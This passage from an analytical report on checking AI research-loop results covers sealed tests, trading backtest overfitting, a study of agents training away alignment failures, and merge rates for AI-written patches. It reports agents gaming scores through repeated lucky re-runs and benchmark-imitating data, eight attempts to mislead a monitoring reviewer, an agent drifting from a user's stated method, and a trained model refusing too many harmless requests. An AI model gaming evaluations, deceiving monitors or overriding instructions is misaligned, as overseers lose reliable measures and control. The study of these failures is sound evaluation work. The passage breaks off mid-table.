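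Reading the code would not always have revealed the problem. In another task, Opus rewrote a routine that the program uses three times under the visible setting and 15 times under the sealed one. The new version needed more of the processor's fastest storage, and 15 copies used it up. The program ran about twice as fast as before in the visible setting and about a third as fast as before in the sealed one, although no line of code mentioned either setting.

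The 30% figure needs careful interpretation. Twelve of the 16 failures ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed, so the apparent gain disappeared but little harm was done. Some of the small losses may be timing noise, and two of these twelve failures involve no fault at all. The other four were serious, with two programs giving wrong results and two running three to four times slower than before. However, the 53 programs also include four that were written for a disclosed setting and count as successes. The serious failures alone are a good reason to run the check, which takes only one more measurement per search. The check has to measure speed as well as correctness, because 14 of the 16 programs gave correct results on the sealed setting.

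Gallego recommends sealing a property that has no short list of possible values. If a parameter can take only three or four standard values, a model can guess them all and write code for each one. It is much harder to write a special case for every way the data might be distributed.

### Forecasts tested on later years

Shin's agent had to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into a single forecast of economic growth in the euro area. The simple average of such predictions is famously hard to beat. The agent could edit only one program, and a locked evaluator measured that program's errors over 65 quarters ending in 2016. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total. The table gives each final program's error divided by the simple average's error, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

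| Search | Search period, to 2016 | Sealed period, 2017–2025 | Sealed period without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 kept its lead, but its improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. Run 3 scored better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average in the sealed period, so ranking the programs by fast score would have put the worst of them second. Even Run 2's success is uncertain, because the sealed period has only 36 quarters and a test of whether the program beats the simple average gave a p-value of 0.127. If the program had no advantage, a result at least this good would arise by chance about one time in eight.

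Shin had asked for a way to tune one particular method and had told the agent not to combine it with others. In Run 2, the agent drifted away from that method and built a different one based on ranking the forecasters. Testing on the later data could not reveal that the agent had changed the question, because the holdout, like the fast score, measured only forecast error. Shin found the change by reading the experiment log.

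### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues combined several of these differences. They chose ten alignment failures, or behaviours developers don't want in a model: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and trying them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and most teams proposed between 150 and 220 methods.

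The tests for prompt injection show how the study divided the work:

| Test | For prompt injection | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing benchmarks | Open-Prompt-Injection and two tests from Tensor Trust | Fast score, visible to the agents |
| Held-out benchmark | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools | Sealed test |
| Capability benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic) and IFEval (following instructions) | Rejecting methods that damage the model |
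| Behavioural audit | Conversations of up to five turns | Final test |
| Larger model | A model with twice as many parameters | Test of scale |

The fast score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If the untrained model scores *b* on a benchmark and the trained model scores *s*, the method has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the distance to a perfect score. For example, going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the distance. The study combines these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't succeed by improving only the easiest one. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the distance.

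For all ten failures, the method with the highest fast score also beat the untrained model on the sealed test. These results are not equally strong evidence, because some sealed tests differ more from the visible benchmarks than others. For hallucination, the agents improved the model's faithfulness to source documents, and the sealed test was a separate dataset about errors in summaries. For power seeking, the sealed test was new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. The researchers also required each sealed test to involve the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks. They consider lying under pressure and lying on instruction to be different problems, and the sealed test for deception covers only lying under pressure. This requirement makes a poor result on a sealed test easier to interpret, but a good result on the deception test doesn't show whether the model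 still lies when instructed to.

#### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of visible benchmarks mattered, the researchers ran one prompt-injection team with Open-Prompt-Injection as its only target. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the sealed benchmark of the main study, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two Tensor Trust tests, which the team had not optimised for. If InjecAgent had been the only sealed test, this narrow method would have passed easily, because a single benchmark covers only a few of the ways a method can fail.

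A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. In all three teams, the typical agent clearly improved on its team's benchmark. But when the researchers scored each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Using different visible benchmarks therefore seems to provide some of the protection of a sealed set, by discouraging narrow methods during the search.

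#### From sealed test to validation set

For the behavioural audit and the test on larger models, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods by fast score on each leaderboard (the top three, according to an appendix) and chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. This made the held-out benchmark a validation set, a set of examples for choosing between candidates. Selection on noise is therefore likely to have inflated the chosen method's held-out score.

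This effect is probably small. The study's benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If three methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the three scores will be about 3 points too high on average. The researchers acknowledge the change of role and treat the audit as the real test because they did not use it to select anything. They also avoid the problem in their claim about all ten failures by using the method with the highest fast score.

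The test on larger models is less independent, because it used the same held-out benchmark that had helped to choose each method. A method that happened to suit those examples could have scored well both times. The improvement held for all ten failures, on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The largest increase in scale, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, was for power seeking, where the sealed games came from a benchmark that the agents had optimised. The behavioural audit of the larger models avoids this overlap and gave similar results.

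#### The behavioural audit

The audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model generates a scenario and exchanges messages with the model under test to try to provoke the unwanted behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Of the sealed tests, the audit is the least like the benchmarks, because it shares no scenarios or format with them. Models trained with the chosen methods scored lower than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

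Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on two of the leaderboards, with 100 conversations for each method:

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved almost all the improvement in the audit. Further gains in the fast score brought little or nothing, perhaps because the upper half of the search mainly fitted the visible benchmarks. The small models may also have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do. With four methods for each of two failures, the data can't separate these explanations. There is a clearer warning in the bottom row of the deception leaderboard, where a method with a positive fast score made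 the model more dishonest than no training did.

#### What the capability check could miss

To exclude methods that make a model safer by making it less useful, the study rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. A method failed only if its entire 95% confidence interval lay below the untrained model's. With 200 IFEval prompts and a score of 70%, each interval extends about 6 points in both directions, so the score has to fall by nearly 13 points before the intervals separate. Chen and colleagues give a similar range of 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

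IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. If the training had no real effect, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. That calculation assumes independent results, and several of the methods share a baseline score, but the pattern still suggests that the training reduced the models' ability to follow instructions.

A paired comparison would be better, and it needs no additional data because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose that training changes 25 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 percentage points. The study's rule would let this pass. If the comparison counts only the 30 answers that changed, the loss is 3.7 standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely to be chance.

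#### Cheating and lucky re-runs

Before each trial, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. After the runs, another monitor reviewed the records of 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and the researchers counted 39 of the methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category.

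Only one of the 39 cases of cheating reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became the method that the study reported. The one that did was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. Re-running a method to get a better score deliberately selects on noise, and a sealed test is a good defence against it. The count includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the agents and their reviewers were the same model, so they may have shared some blind spots.

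#### When the audit becomes the target

In further experiments, the researchers used the Petri audit, which was a sealed test in the main study, as the fast validator. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures together. After more than 50 attempts, its best result closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because 65% is the highest of many scores from the fast validator, the comparison probably makes Sonnet 5's result look somewhat better than it is.

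A week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model shows what can go wrong when an audit becomes the target. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the distance, on a measure that also rewards improving many behaviours at once, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed all their checks closed 21.6%. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 refused too much. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added a separate check for it before the run began.

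## Walk-forward tests, paper trading and live trading

In trading research, the candidate is a rule for buying and selling, and the fast validator is a backtest, a simulation of how the rule would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the rule's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Researchers normally subtract the interest on cash from the returns first and annualize the ratio. A rule that earns 10% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

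Sealing a trading test is difficult because past prices are public. The best slow check uses prices that don't exist yet. After the backtest, researchers therefore have three kinds of check, each slower and closer to the goal than the last:

| Stage | How it works | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-forward test | The researcher fits the rule on, say, 2010–2014, tests it on 2015, moves both periods forward a year and repeats | Dates outside the data that shaped the rule | That nobody knew what happened on those dates, and that simulated trades are realistic |
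| Paper trading | The rule trades on current prices with imaginary money | Dates and news that did not exist during the search | That the market would have accepted every order at the recorded price |
| Live trading | The rule trades with real money, usually a small amount at first | Real fills, costs and market impact | That larger orders would do as well as small ones |

A fill is the price and quantity at which an order goes through, and market impact is the price change the order causes.

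### Reusing the same history

A walk-forward test is a fair check of a rule that nobody has changed in response to the test's results. If a loop edits the rule and reruns the test, each run still keeps the dates in order, but the loop now selects rules that did well in the test years, so those years have become part of the fast validator.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give further reasons to distrust a reserve taken from historical data. The researcher may already have used the data, and an experienced researcher remembers roughly how markets behaved in the reserved years. They also cite advice not to hold back data from a sample of fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a rule that trades weekly. Reserving the latest years keeps the data most like the present out of the search. A good result on the reserve is also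 weaker evidence if the researcher tried a thousand rules than if he tried one, but the test does not account for the number tried.

As Shin recognised, a language model may also have read about the test years during training. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

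A model with this knowledge could propose a rule that suits 2022 without seeing any prices, and a walk-forward test would not detect this. Researchers can hide company names and dates, but *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, points out that other clues may still identify the period. Testing only on dates after the model's training cutoff is safer but leaves a short sample. Switching the loop to a newer model shortens the sample further, because the newer model may have read about dates after the old model's cutoff.

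Careless dating of news can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a rule can trade at the 4:00 p.m. closing price on news published at 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded from the next market opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

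To check for such leaks, Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions on a copy of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If this changes anything in the agent's input up to that day, the input must have contained future data. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the days were at fixed points in the period.

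### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Even without leaks, the best of many backtests usually overstates how well a strategy will perform, for the reason given in the section on why the fast score drifts. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) correct the Sharpe ratio for this selection effect and for non-normal returns.

The researcher starts with the trial count, *N*, and the variance *V* of the trials' Sharpe ratios. These two numbers give a threshold, which is roughly the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* worthless rules would show on average:

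SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. Suppose a researcher tries 100 worthless rules whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, the expression in brackets is 2.53, and the threshold is 1.27. If the researcher reports only the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio, it will look very good.

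A spread of 0.5 is realistic for four years of data, because luck alone gives the Sharpe ratios of worthless rules a standard deviation of about 1/√years. With one year of data, the standard deviation is about 1, and the best of 100 worthless rules has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. In a separate paper, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues give a limit of 45 variations of a strategy for five years of daily data. By the same formula, the best of 45 worthless rules would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

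The second step measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, is above the threshold and converts the distance into a probability:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

*T* is the number of returns, γ₃ is their skewness and γ₄ is their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. Both Sharpe ratios are per period (per day, for example) instead of per year. The denominator makes the test stricter for a profitable rule with occasional large losses. With annual Sharpe ratios and roughly normal returns, the expression in brackets is approximately (SR − SR₀) × √years. A common standard is a DSR of at least 0.95.

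The correction depends on an accurate trial count. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, each run five times. The trial count is 12 if the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, but 60 if they pick the best single run.

Near-copies of a rule can also distort the threshold. If a loop adds 900 near-copies of an average rule to the 100 rules above, *N* rises to 1,000, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.16. This lowers the threshold from 1.27 to about 0.5, which makes the winner look better. An owner should merge near-copies before calculating the threshold.

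### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, measures whether choosing the winner of a backtest is any use. It is the probability that the best rule on one part of the data does worse than the median rule on the rest. Bailey and colleagues estimate it by reusing the same history many times:

1. Put the returns of all the rules side by side, with one column for each rule and one row for each day.
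2. Cut the rows into consecutive blocks, typically 16.
3. Choose eight blocks, find the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio on them, and record its rank among all the rules on the other eight.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
5. Count how often the winner ranked at or below the median. That fraction is the PBO.

If results in one half of the data were unrelated to results in the other half, the PBO would average about 0.5. *Backtesting and Validation*, a chapter from an online course, recommends rejecting a strategy if the PBO exceeds 0.05, a limit it attributes to Bailey and colleagues.

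The method needs the full returns of every discarded rule, so a loop that saves only final scores can't calculate the PBO later. The PBO also depends on how the rules rank rather than whether they profit, so if all of them lose money, the one that loses least can rank first in both halves and produce a PBO near zero. Because every block comes from the same history, the PBO can't detect a change in the market after that history ends.

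### Backtests compared with later results

Quantopian ran an online platform where the public could write and backtest trading strategies. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with at least six months of later performance. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies whose creators had run more backtests, as one would expect if selection caused much of it.

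The 2.5% figure makes backtests look slightly worse than they are, because six months of returns are also a poor measure of a strategy. Over six months, luck alone makes measured Sharpe ratios vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true ratios of the 888 strategies had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would let us predict only about 11% of the variation in later results. The link between the gap and the number of backtests is therefore better evidence of overfitting than the low correlation.

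Professionally marketed strategies show a similar decline. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 of them across five asset classes. According to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), the median fall in the Sharpe ratio from the backtest to the "live" period was 73%. A fall of that size would reduce a backtested ratio of 1.2 to about 0.3. Some of the decline may come from market changes or from other investors copying the strategies, and a comparison of averages can't separate these causes from overfitting.

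### A search that counts its own trials

In *What survives honest evaluation*, Gençay (2026) applied these tools to strategies that language models had designed. The paper is an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, so others need to confirm its results.

In Gençay's system, the model assembles strategies from a list of approved components instead of writing code, and none of the components uses future prices. The system records every strategy it tests, so researchers don't have to estimate the number of trials. For the main experiments, the search used data on 453 large American companies from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay reserved 2022 to 2025 for the final evaluation. All results include estimated trading costs.

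Gençay first planted a strategy that used each stock's return on the following day, to test whether statistical corrections would catch it. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 in the search period and 51.5 in the evaluation period. Its DSR was 1.00, and it passed the PBO test. Neither correction caught the leak because both assume that each backtest uses only information available at the time. Testing on the sealed years didn't expose it either, because the strategy could use the following day's returns there too. Anyone would distrust a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a smaller leak, such as Wang's misdated headlines, could produce a believable one.

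OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were valid. A few reference strategies brought the trial count to 102. The best proposed strategy bet against recent price movements and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the search period, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. Its ratio exceeded the 1.21 threshold for 102 trials by 0.48. Over five years, that is about 0.48 × √5 = 1.07 standard errors, which gives the DSR of 0.86 that Gençay reports. With a trial count of one, the same result would have had a DSR above 0.99.

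In the evaluation period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while the equal holding earned 40.8%. The PBO had been 0.01, below even the strict limit of 0.05, because the winner kept its high rank among strategies that mostly lost money.

Gençay repeated the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, in five shorter runs of GPT-4.1, and on a set of 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies:

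| Search | Best Sharpe ratio in the search period | DSR | PBO | Sharpe ratio in the evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 proposals | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, five shorter runs | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Search on 39 funds | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |

Every strategy that the models discovered failed at least one test. On the 39 funds, the high PBO was a correct warning before Gençay opened the evaluation period. The five shorter runs, however, all found similar strategies, which later returned 26% to 33%. This similarity shows that the model tends to find this kind of strategy, but it provides little new evidence about the strategy itself, because all five runs used the same history.

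The rejections on American stocks are weaker evidence than they seem. A strategy passed the final evaluation only if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio excluded zero, which over four years requires a ratio of about 1. An S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.67 and would also have failed. In the nine-year evaluation on the 39 funds, the S&P 500 fund and an equal holding of all 39 both passed, so it is possible to pass the test. Gençay acknowledges that failing it does not prove that a strategy is worthless.

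The models' strategies failed even though two biases probably favoured them. The stock list consisted mostly of companies that are prominent today, which leaves out many that failed, and the models' training data may have covered the evaluation years. The nine-year evaluation also included a portfolio with random weights, which made 23%, so a profit in unseen years does not by itself show skill.

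The DSR depends on the search as well as the strategy. The same equally weighted portfolio of American stocks had a DSR of 0.99 in one experiment and 0.45 in another, where GPT-4.1's varied proposals had raised the threshold. Gençay considers 0.99 the fair figure because nobody had searched for this portfolio.

### How other studies test their strategies

Few published studies are this careful. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models in November 2026. Before the audit, Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions and five predictions. Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test:

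| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the test deduct trading costs? | 51% deduct none, 40% use a flat rate and 9% estimate costs from data |
| How long is the test? | The median is 12 months |
| Does the paper correct for the number of trials? | 9% do |
| Does it deduct costs, control for the model's memory and report a trial count? | Five papers do all three |

For 51 papers, Zhang could not establish that the test came after the model's training cutoff. Only one of them controlled for what the model might remember. Two of Zhang's predictions about reporting practice held, and three failed. Zhang predicted, for example, that fewer than 10% of papers would report a trial count, but 40% reported one or corrected for it. However, more than half of the counts reported without a correction were repeated runs of a single configuration, usually three to five. Repeated runs measure how much a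 result varies by chance, but they don't show how many configurations the researchers tried before choosing that one.

Thirteen papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. In a one-year test, the best of about 27 independent, worthless rules would also have a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on average. A reader who doesn't know how many strategies were tried therefore can't rule out that the 13 reported ones are worthless, though this doesn't show that they are.

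The audit has its own weaknesses. Language models coded the papers, although a program checked every supporting quotation against the text and a second pass over 18 papers produced mostly the same codes. The papers came from a single collection, and Zhang sells research tools in this field.

Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a smaller, hand-picked sample. None of the 18 studies they reviewed fully documented the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, the costs or the selection of configurations. FinMem's developers, for example, chose a risk setting based on its return in the test period. They then reported five repeated runs and a significance test, but neither corrects for using the test period to choose the setting.

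### Live and look-ahead-free benchmarks

Live benchmarks avoid leaks by letting models trade on current prices and news. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 language models for 50 days on American stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Despite its name, the benchmark is a form of paper trading. It assumes that the simulated trades don't move prices and, as Xu and colleagues note, leaves out fees and spreads (the difference between buying and selling prices).

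Fifty trading days are too few to rank the models. Over that period, luck alone gives Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the best of 21 independent models with no skill would show a ratio above 4. The real spread is probably smaller because the models traded the same stocks in the same market. Wang also points out that each day of a live test happens only once. A model released next year can't trade the days on which this year's models competed.

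Wang's own benchmark replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Agents see each headline only after its publication time. In some runs, Wang also replaced company names and dates with codes to make the companies and periods harder to recognise.

The main question was whether the agents earned alpha, the return left after subtracting what a portfolio earns from exposure to the market and common investment styles. None of the 91 runs of six models had a statistically significant alpha. An alpha below about 14% a year would probably have gone undetected in a single run, so the average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

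Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random stock from the same industry. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where the 50th would mean no skill. Giving the agents no headlines, or headlines about the wrong companies, did not clearly change their returns. Returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points between two runs that used different random seeds but were otherwise identical, so one run per model would be a poor basis for choosing between models.

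These results apply to small and medium-sized models that trade directly from a simple prompt. A research loop that tests thousands of rules might find something such an agent misses, but its results would also need correcting for many more trials.

### How long a test has to last

Time is the main limit on every check in this section. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors a result is from zero, is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, researchers look for a t-statistic of at least 2. A rule with a respectable true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 takes about 11 years, on average, to reach that level.

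Even then, it has only an even chance of passing, because luck is as likely to put the measured value below 2 as above it. An 80% chance takes twice as long:

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the average t-statistic is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |

Wang's data support the approximation: the median width of the confidence interval for a Sharpe ratio over about one year was 3.9, and the formula gives 3.92. Gençay notes that firms making thousands of trades a day can demonstrate their skill in months. This fits the formula because luck averages out over many independent bets, which produces a very high annual Sharpe ratio. Splitting one bet into a hundred smaller orders doesn't have this effect because the orders aren't independent.

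Three months of paper trading therefore can't confirm a moderate edge. Over that period, a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 will have an average t-statistic of only 0.5. But three months can reveal a gross failure. If the Sharpe ratio was 3 in the backtest and is −2 in paper trading, the difference is 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be bad luck. Paper trading can also reveal faults that can be detected without statistics, such as data that arrive too late to use or a rule that trades ten times as often as in the backtest.

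Paper-trading many candidates at once brings back the selection problem. If a team runs 20 worthless rules for three months and keeps the best, its annualized Sharpe ratio will average about 3.7. The team needs to count these trials as carefully as those in the backtest, or retest the winner on later dates.

Quantopian required at least six months of unseen data before it put money into a strategy, a figure Wiecki calls "rather arbitrary". *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test of that length. Zhang built a loop, modelled partly on autoresearch, in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them. The loop rejects near-copies of earlier proposals and can use its final test period only once. The program permanently records that use before reading the data, so a crash after that point still uses up the test.

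One of the model's proposals was a rule for selling options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the search period, 3.34 in a six-month validation period and 0.26 in the six-month final test. Zhang rejected the rule, although it had still made a small profit. Assuming that these are annual figures and that returns are roughly normal, a rule with a true ratio of 3 would do this badly less than 3% of the time, and a rule with a true ratio of 1 about 30% of the time. The final test was therefore good evidence that the earlier scores were too high, but weak evidence that the rule had no value.

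### Real fills, costs and market impact

Costs can decide whether a rule is worth using. TradingAgents is a system in which several language models divide the work of a trading firm. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of it on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. The published figures aren't enough to reconstruct the calculation.

A wrong cost assumption can make a good trading rule fail or a bad one pass. Zhang's loop rejected two candidates because they failed with doubled costs, although nobody had measured the original costs. It also used up one final test before anyone had checked the cost assumed in that test. Before opening the final test, Zhang now measures the cost of entering a trade. Zhang also reports the break-even cost, the level at which a rule stops making money. One options rule passed every test in the search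 and validation periods at an assumed cost of 0.5% of the spread's width (the distance between the two option prices that define the trade). At 1% it would still make money but would fail at least one of those tests, so a modest error in the assumed cost could change the result.

Costs can be measured much sooner than profitability, which takes years. The owner can compare the price of each live trade with the price the backtest would have assumed at that moment, which removes most of the market's movement from the comparison. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1% across trades, the standard error of its average after 200 trades is only 0.007%. A few months of live trading can then show whether the cost assumption is right, even if the profits are still too noisy to judge.

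Small trades limit losses but provide little information about market impact. Gençay and Wang both assume in their simulations that impact grows with the square root of the order's size relative to normal trading volume. Under that assumption, an order 100 times as large moves the price ten times as far. A rule that earns 0.10% per trade and loses 0.02% to impact in a small live test would lose 0.20% to impact at 100 times the size, so it would lose money on average. The owner can increase the trade size in steps and measure the fills again at each step.

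## Expert review of selected results

An expert who reads a result in full can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the comparison behind it is fair, and whether anyone could use the work as it stands. No automatic score covers these questions. But experts often disagree, so a single review is a noisy measurement.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers the clearest data on this because both kinds of test already exist there. The fast validator is a set of automatic tests, and the slow test is whether a maintainer, someone responsible for a shared code project, merges a patch (a proposed change) into the official version.

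METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests, and it passed all of them in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one contained a functional error that the tests did not detect. METR estimated that these four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, while the original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. Four patches are very few, and METR graded them itself instead of asking the maintainers.

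METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much larger and fixes the second problem. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five language models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

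Together, the two differences imply that the maintainers would merge about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. They rejected patches for poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the difference between their gaps could reflect the projects or just the two reviewers.

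METR does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But the comparison is still relevant to anyone running a research loop that promotes candidates on test results alone, because those candidates are not revised after review either.

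### Papers that the original authors rejected

Research papers have no equivalent of a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for GPUs. One of the researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

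The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers objected to their reasoning. One agent had to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment were flawless, and rerunning the code would not reveal the problem.

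The other agent studied how to control the personality traits of a language model. Late in the project, it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. It kept the paper and narrowed the claim. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, found the choice of traits arbitrary and questioned why the remaining result mattered.

Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias probably doesn't fully explain the rejections, because both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind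 of work.

### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that a database predicts to be stable. The laboratory then measures how the product scatters X-rays, and software compares the pattern with the one expected from the target compound. If the target seems to make up more than half of the product, the attempt counts as a success. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

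Specialists objected within weeks. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the results compound by compound and concluded that none was new. Of the 36 that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, they found errors in 35. Some had more than one:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
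|---|---|
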